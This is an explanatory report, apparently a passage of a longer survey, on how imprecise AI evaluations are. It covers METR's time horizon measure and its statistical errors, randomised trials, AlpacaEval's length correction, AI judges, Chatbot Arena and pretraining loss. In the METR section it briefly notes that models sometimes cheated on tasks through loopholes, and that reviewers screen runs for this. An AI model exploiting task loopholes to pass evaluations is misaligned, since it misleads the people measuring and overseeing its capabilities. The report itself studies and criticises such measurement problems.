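The comparison covers only three projects, and the known-good patches were small, averaging about 17 changed lines. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as human contributors normally do. The result is a good reason to review AI patches before accepting them, but it doesn't show that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable ones. The automatic score may still be useful to a developer who wants to know whether a patch fixes a bug, but a maintainer who will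 look after the code for years needs the fuller review.

### Why trials are not a perfect standard

Trials can settle disputes that benchmarks can't. Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several to lower their estimates of risk somewhat. The trial also measured how often novices succeeded without AI, which the experts and forecasters had disagreed about. But a trial's results have errors too, as any evaluation's do.

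The most obvious problem with trials is that their results can be out of date by the time they appear. The Center for Global Development notes that a randomised trial can take two years or more from planning to final results, by which time the AI model may no longer be available. The biology trial was quicker, but its results still came out six months after the last session. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants had it for only part of the time. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends regular trials to validate benchmarks, ideally one every six months, and identifies a shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than cost.

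A trial also measures people, tools and training together. If novices get little help from a model, the model may be weak or the novices may be using it badly, and different training could change the result. A benchmark that disagrees with a trial isn't necessarily invalid, because it might accurately measure what an agent can do alone and still not predict how much the agent helps a beginner.

One trial of one model also cannot show whether a benchmark predicts real-world benefit. Evaluators would need to randomly assign several models with different benchmark scores to people doing the same work, then check whether the benefit rises with the score. METR's fixed-task pilot is the smallest version of this experiment, with only two models. A benchmark with no predictive value would have a 50% chance of correctly ranking two models by benefit, but only a 1 in 120 chance of correctly ranking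 five.

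## The METR time horizon from 2025 to 2026

METR, which ran the developer trials, is better known for a chart of AI progress that plots leading models by release date and time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it is expected to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025) introduced the measure, and METR has since changed the tasks, the statistics and the software. METR also publishes its data, so outsiders have been able to check the results, and the method's errors are unusually well documented for a new one.

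### How METR times the tasks

Each task has written instructions, a computer to work on and a program that marks the result pass or fail. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and until November 2026 they took people from about a second to 30 hours. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, whereas an ordinary average would be 5. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 paper, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make the human times about 25% longer.

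The engineers have little or no prior knowledge of the project. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an AI works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR counts work as a single long task only if people couldn't easily split it up, as when debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore don't count as a thousand-hour task.

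When nobody succeeds at a task, or METR has nobody to try it, an expert's estimate replaces the measured time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%. The share is much higher among the long tasks that matter most for the newest models. In the January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

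### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR runs a model on each task several times, usually six or eight, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. It then fits a curve to the results. The formula, which Alexander Barry explains in a March 2026 note for METR, resembles the item response model used for shortened tests, with the task's human time as its difficulty:

success probability = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

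Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Solving the same formula for a probability of 80% gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours (12 × 0.099) if the slope is 0.6 and about 2.1 hours (12 × 0.177) if the slope is 0.8. The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope, and METR does not measure it separately. Kwa points out that improving at long tasks can even shorten a model's 80% horizon, because the added successes flatten the whole curve.

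To fit the curve, a program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks belong to the same family, and a family of 16 tasks has as much influence on the fit as four unrelated tasks. The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then attempts.

Tasks of the same length can differ widely in how often a model succeeds at them. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original version. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying after a failure is therefore less likely to work than a 50% success rate suggests, and a success is more likely to be repeated. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which a model has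 a 50% chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. On average, this horizon was 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and the runs were independent, slopes of 0.6 to 0.8 would make it 8 to 16 times shorter.

### Versions from March 2025 to November 2026

The original suite had 170 tasks, and the time horizon of leading models on it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. Many of the revised or removed tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model cheat.

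| Model | Original 50% horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. This means the growth rate is about 26% higher, although METR describes it as 20% more rapid progress, which is the reduction in doubling time. The new estimate lies within the old one's confidence interval, but this is only limited reassurance, because the interval shows how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and most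 of these tasks were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new version measures a slightly different quantity.

At the same time, METR changed the software that runs the agents. It checked the effect of this change separately and found it was small on the new tasks, where o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes with the new.

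On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had included regularisation, a penalty that in this case discouraged steep slopes. Most of the evidence about a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if the curve passes through 80% success at two hours, a slope of 0.8 gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours and a slope of 0.7 gives 14.5 hours. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The penalty had raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend look slightly too steep.

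Although the time horizon scale has no maximum, METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledged that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less and that METR had to build much longer ones. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

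METR's next major revision came on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evidence on the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. The article reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that a long time horizon on tasks a program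 can score doesn't guarantee good judgement on other tasks.

### How large the errors are

Barry's March note estimates how much each source of error could affect version 1.1. The table gives the effect on recent models.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not given separately |
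| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with other reasonable curves | Up to 100% higher |
| Noise in human times | Perhaps 30% lower after correction (0% to 60%) | Perhaps 20% higher (0% to 50%) |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Larger changes, mostly downward |

METR's confidence intervals include only the error from the choice of tasks and from variation between runs. Barry considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to 30 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the estimate.

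Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures can distort the curve. For a model with a 12-hour horizon, a slope of 0.8 implies a 0.5% chance of failing a one-minute task, while a slope of 0.6 implies 2%. A few failures on short tasks can therefore lower the slope and raise the 50% horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, which lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

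That is a validity problem, because a measure of capability shouldn't fall when a model does better. Barry tried eleven other ways of fitting the data and tested how well each predicted results on task families left out of the fit. The best was one of the simplest, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model.

Human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging four attempts would reduce the factor of 3 to about 1.6. At the top of the range, this noise can make a model seem more capable than it is. If twenty tasks truly take 8 hours, some will look like 16-hour tasks by chance, and a model that passes those will be credited with completing 16-hour tasks.

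Nobody can remove this noise from the data, so Barry added more of it, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the 30% reduction in the table. His range is 0% to 60% because the method relies on the trend continuing into a region with no data.

A few results can change a model's time horizon substantially. Leaving out the public tasks, which make up only about 15% of the suite, cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of its advantage on the public tasks came from five machine learning research problems taken from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is good at this kind of optimisation problem in general. Barry suspects that the drop is due to a handful of influential tasks rather than a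 leak.

### What an interval of 5 to 66 hours can support

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by METR researcher Cotra (2026), gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or 3.6 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress.

The upper end is particularly weak. No task in the suite took longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour figure comes entirely from extending the curve past the data. Cotra notes that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Because there are so few long tasks that the model always fails, some of the bootstrap's random samples contain almost no evidence of where its ability ends.

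The lower end of the interval is based on many more tasks, and it is good evidence that Opus 4.6 was well ahead of GPT-4 (a horizon of a few minutes) and o3 (about two hours). The interval doesn't establish how much better Opus 4.6 was than Opus 4.5 (about five hours). A direct comparison would be more precise because both models attempted the same tasks, though Kwa expects the improvement to be small. Kwa adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

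The estimate of 12 hours is probably also too high. Fitting other reasonable curves, correcting for noisy human times and excluding public tasks all reduce it, though each correction alone leaves the horizon inside the interval. The effects overlap, so multiplying the three reductions together would overstate the total.

Even so, the result changed a forecast. In January, Cotra had predicted that the leading horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks by then. This follows even from the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, if progress continued at the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days. Reaching 24 hours would then take 2.2 doublings, or about nine and a half months. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take 15 months, so the conclusion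 depends more on the trend than on the exact horizon.

Someone deciding whether it is safe to give Opus 4.6 access to a week-long project would learn much less, because the interval includes horizons of both 6 and 40 hours.

### Why the trend is steadier than the horizons

If the leading horizon grew from 4 to 256 minutes in 30 months, it would have doubled six times, or once every five months. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, the true horizons would be 2 and 128 minutes, and the doubling time would still be five months. If that error affected only the long tasks, the true growth would be from 4 to 128 minutes, and the doubling time would be six months. A twofold error in the final horizon would therefore change the doubling time by only a fifth.

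*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 29, 2026) tested this on METR's data. METR treats each human time as exact, but the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the trend. This widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

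METR had deliberately left out failed human attempts. Kwa explains that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length, and agrees that counting those failures would make the measured times longer. Both choices are defensible, so this convention alone makes a horizon uncertain by at least a quarter.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger engineers. If so, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the trend would show slower progress than there was. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without data that METR hasn't released. Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham: most of the long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

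A well-measured doubling time also doesn't determine the shape of future growth. Jonas Moss argued in a February 2026 post that METR's data can't distinguish between different trajectories. METR replies on its results page that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. This rules out some shapes, but not an exponential that gradually speeds up. Kwa accepts that there is little data on this point and that it matters a great deal. In one forecasting model, changing the assumed acceleration moves the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

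The next few doublings are uncertain too. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings. Starting in February 2026, this would take until spring 2028 at seven months per doubling, but only until mid-2027 at 131 days.

Moss's post also argued that METR's 80% horizons were wrong by about a factor of ten. According to Zhao's summary, Moss allowed tasks that take humans the same time to differ in difficulty, which separates a model's success rate on a typical task from its average across all tasks of that length. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on four-fifths of one-hour tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 76%, so one hour is beyond its 80% horizon, even though it would complete a typical one-hour task 95% of the time. Users therefore need to know which of these two success rates an 80% horizon is meant to reflect.

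### Whether human time measures difficulty for an AI

In METR's time horizon formula, a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall.

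The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. In that range, a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for an AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve wasn't fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They compared their two new statistical models with the version of METR's method that gives every AI the same slope. Both new models did better on all 12 measures of prediction error. The improvement came mainly from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's original confidence intervals. All the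 curves nearly coincided for the strongest AIs, so the correction changes the estimates for AIs from the GPT-4 era more than those for recent ones.

One of the new models also estimates each AI's general ability on the suite, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the new model's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are wrong.

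Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for a valid horizon and assume the first three: that the tasks represent real work, that one difficulty per task and one ability per AI are enough, and that human time means the same thing across tasks. They examine only whether human time predicts an AI's success and whether equal steps on the chart mean the same thing. In October they thought it would be difficult to extend the suite past 30 hours, and warned that the relationship between human time and AI success could change there. METR added much longer tasks a month later. If difficulty barely rises over part of the new range, models will cross it quickly and the doubling time will look shorter even if ability isn't growing faster. Researchers need to check for this before closely comparing any doubling time based on the new tasks with earlier rates.

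The horizon is even less informative about how the risk of failure changes during a task. Ord suggested in 2025 that agents have a constant risk of failing for each minute the task would take a human, and concluded a year later that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's curve can't distinguish between a rising, falling or constant risk when the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, because differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

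Zhao also tested whether the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to cause much of the drop, and the tasks were artificial. The result is still a good reason not to treat a ten-hour task as ten one-hour tasks in a row.

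### The critics and METR's replies

The most common complaint is that the longest horizons depend on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 blog post by shash42, makes this point and adds that the tasks cover topics AI developers already train for. A developer could improve a model on those topics and add several hours to its horizon without improving it much at anything else.

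METR's main response was to add tasks, and version 1.1 more than doubled the number of long ones. Most of the suite is also private, which makes memorisation harder, but Kwa concedes that developers can still train on similar problems. Any task that a program can mark can also be used for training, so a benchmark that never overestimated real performance would need tasks more realistic than those developers can build themselves.

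Nathan Witkin, who published *Against the METR Graph* in January 2026, rejects a common defence of the trend, which is that METR found similar exponential growth in several fields when it calculated horizons from other benchmarks. In a reply to readers at Transformer, he argues that these benchmarks share METR's faults. Many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and developers train for them too. This is a strong objection, and the same one that Campbell and Fiske raised to agreement between similar methods. The other benchmarks are still some evidence that the trend is not an accident of METR's task selection, but they are not evidence against an error common to all of them.

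METR doesn't claim that time horizons carry over from one field to another. Kwa reports that they are similar for maths but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer through its screen. In some fields, how long a task takes people is hardly related to whether a model succeeds. METR found only a weak relationship for video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether a model could do it, and Kwa doesn't know why.

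The gap with everyday work may be even larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. An extrapolated 80% horizon for September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

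This comparison is stronger evidence against the forecasts than against METR's measurements. The 26.7-hour figure came from converting scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index into time horizons, and METR had already warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When Naam compared the same models in both sets of data, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold. An 80% horizon is also a demanding measure for everyday work. If a fifth of requests fail because they are vague or depend on something the AI can't access, the 80% horizon will be close to zero however capable the model is. But a 33-fold gap is too large to dismiss, and it is a clear reason not to use METR's horizons to decide how much work a company can hand over to AI.

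Kwa would agree with that warning. Kwa writes that measuring how much AI speeds up research requires records of how long people spend prompting it and checking its output, and METR now measures the speed-up in separate trials. Kwa still defends the narrower conclusion that horizons spanning several orders of magnitude show the rate of improvement on software and research tasks, even when each one is imprecise.

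### Whether precision and validity improved

Estimates for a given model were more precise in version 1.1 than in the original version, though mostly for the strongest model, Opus 4.5. Its interval narrowed from an 11.5-fold range to a 4.3-fold range, mainly because version 1.1 included more long tasks. GPT-5's interval covered a 4.1-fold range in both versions.

METR's estimates for the newest models became less precise. The interval for Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of the leading models when METR introduced the measure, covered a 3.4-fold range. Eleven months later, the interval for Opus 4.6 covered a 12.5-fold range, because models had improved faster than METR could add suitable tasks. The longer tasks of November 2026 address this shortage, but they will narrow the intervals only if the leading models still fail enough of them.

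The doubling time is estimated more precisely than any of these horizons. Its 95% interval for models since 2023 was 129 to 211 days in the original version and 107 to 161 days in version 1.1. The estimate shifted between versions by about as much as the remaining uncertainty on either side of it, so the choice of tasks now matters as much as their number.

The evidence on validity is more mixed. METR removed faulty tasks and corrected its fitting program, and outsiders found where the scale in minutes is misleading. The open-ended tasks added in November cover work that the original suite didn't cover. But the human times became less reliable for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 longest tasks in the original version (43%) and for 5 of 31 in version 1.1 (16%). Timing people on even longer tasks will cost more, so this problem will probably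 grow.

The original trend has also been tested once as a forecast. At seven months per doubling, the leading horizon should have grown about 2.4-fold in the nine months after the paper appeared. By Kwa's account, it grew about sixfold. Growth continued as the paper predicted, but much faster than its headline rate.

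## How other imprecise evaluation methods developed

METR's time horizon is one of many evaluation methods that started with large errors. The histories of a few others show how well their early figures predicted their later quality. These histories can't show how often imprecise methods eventually succeed, because researchers tend to drop failed methods without publishing anything about them.

### AlpacaEval's correction for length

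AlpacaEval uses one AI model to judge other models' answers. Each model being tested answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that each answer is better than a baseline model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the two answers but didn't correct for length, because people in its data also preferred longer answers.

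The benchmark then became a public leaderboard, which gave developers a reason to exploit that preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much they could gain. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when the prompt asked it to be concise and 64.3% when the prompt asked for as much detail as possible. AlpacaEval's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with that of Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, even though one line in a prompt could change a score by 41 points.

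To correct the bias, Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero and recalculated the win rates. The baseline model's range of win rates shrank to 41.9–51.6%, and the correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98. With only 38 models, the rise in correlation could be chance (p = 0.07), so the smaller range is better evidence that the correction worked.

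They also tried two simpler corrections and tested whether cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters would unfairly raise its score under each one.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and detailed answers | Points gained by cutting off bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
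| Dividing by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Balancing long and short answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The balancing method, which Dubois and colleagues rejected, averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. A model could cut off 775 of its 805 answers and lose on all of them, but keep 30 good long answers that win 90% of the time. Its ordinary win rate would be about 3%, but its balanced win rate would be 45%. Balancing had looked like an improvement on the original on the first two measures in the table, and only a deliberate attempt to cheat exposed this fault.

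The regression had a milder form of this weakness. Its first version gave the truncated answers a win rate of 25.9%, compared with 3.7% on the original measure. Adding a penalty that limits the size of the length correction reduced the 25.9% to 12.2%.

### AI judges in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, length bias seemed to have almost disappeared. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 AI judges. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. Newer models may not be the whole explanation, since the correlation was only 0.003 for GPT-4o, from May 2024. Norman and colleagues also used a different test, comparing existing answers of different lengths, whereas Dubois and colleagues asked models to write longer ones.

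Some judges remained biased towards the first or second answer. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test (reliability above 0.95) but favoured one position by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively.

Judges have improved at judging some things but not others. The table gives their agreement with the reference answers, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect.

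| Judge | MT-Bench: which answer people prefer | JudgeBench: which answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Newer judges are far better at identifying correct answers but hardly better at predicting human preferences. People also prefer different answers, which limits how well any judge can predict their preferences on MT-Bench.

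Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench scores only about 0.48 after correction for chance agreement. If there were two equally common answers, that correction alone would lower 85% to 0.70. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

In specialist fields, AI judges' agreement with experts is mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement in many settings, but large differences between tasks, grading criteria and models. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three AI judges of legal reasoning agreed with each other more than three human experts did (0.41 against 0.09), but each AI judge correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the experts' average.

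That last result is weaker evidence against the AI judges than it looks, because the experts' judgments may have been too noisy to test them. If the experts' disagreement was random, the average of three experts would have a reliability of only about 0.23, and even a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.48 with that average.

AI judges are now common in commercial evaluation. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Chehbouni and colleagues, who argue that enthusiasm for AI judges has outpaced checks on their validity. The Remote Labor Index shows the danger, since its automated judge matched human judges on older models but overrated newer ones by a factor of two to three.

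### Chatbot Arena and the limits of more votes

AlpacaEval's correction used Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, as its standard. Since 2023, visitors to the site have entered a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

Chance error falls predictably as votes accumulate. For two evenly matched models compared directly, the standard error of the rating difference is about 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes. The 95% interval is about ±22 points with 1,000 votes and ±2 points with 100,000. By April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) could draw on about 2 million votes covering 243 models.

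More votes on Chatbot Arena give a better estimate of what voters like, but the voters are internet users, who may reward an answer's style more than its factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues called Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" for this reason.

Singh and colleagues found that the site let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the score by about 100 points.

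If ten identical versions each received 3,000 votes, luck would make the best score about 10 points too high on average, so most of the 100-point gain must come from real differences in how much voters like each version. That is less of a problem if the developer releases the winning version, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

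Developers also had unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all votes and prompts, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site also stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, which can distort the remaining models' ratings.

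The paper acknowledges that several of its researchers work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard. Its main recommendations, to publish every result and limit the number of private versions, would be sensible whoever proposed them, and collecting more votes would not achieve the same thing.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of capability

Pretraining loss, by contrast, was precise from the start, but its meaning was uncertain. As a model reads unfamiliar text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

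Loss can be measured without a grader, and one document provides thousands of predictions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure for developers and published OpenAI's own figures. On a sample of the company's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics.

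Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 published models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The cause is less clear, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster decline is partly due to accumulated research and may not last.

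The sample is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, but doubts that it is. Models from different developers are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently.

The larger problem is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks and learn from rewards. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz adds that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's models became much more capable.

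*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated the size of this gap for 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) isn't reflected in the loss. The result was similar for code, web pages and other text. Loss and release date together explained 90% of the variation in index scores, but that figure doesn't show how much loss explains on its own.

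Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Developers could respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Ivanov notes that they might also raise the loss artificially. For example, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be very capable.

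Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. This prediction would be a useful test of predictive validity if he named the capabilities in advance. So far, people have matched losses to capabilities only after seeing both.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

METR also tried to measure how fast a developer's models were improving. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

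The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

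Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces earlier estimates from at least 1.5 in one Anthropic system card to about 1.7 in another. The rise to 1.9 doesn't show that the method became more accurate, because the 1.9 estimate included more internal models and the true rate may also have changed.

METR guesses that AI assistance is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. A 2026 comment by nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may instead have got a one-off benefit that OpenAI got earlier. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If the benefit was one-off, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new rate, whereas growing help from AI should make it faster still. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) shows that a sudden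 jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the graph well.

Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with that evidence, they might not be able to, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of the same report. Even the later estimate, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, can't establish whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

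### Self-reported speed-ups, a method that hasn't improved

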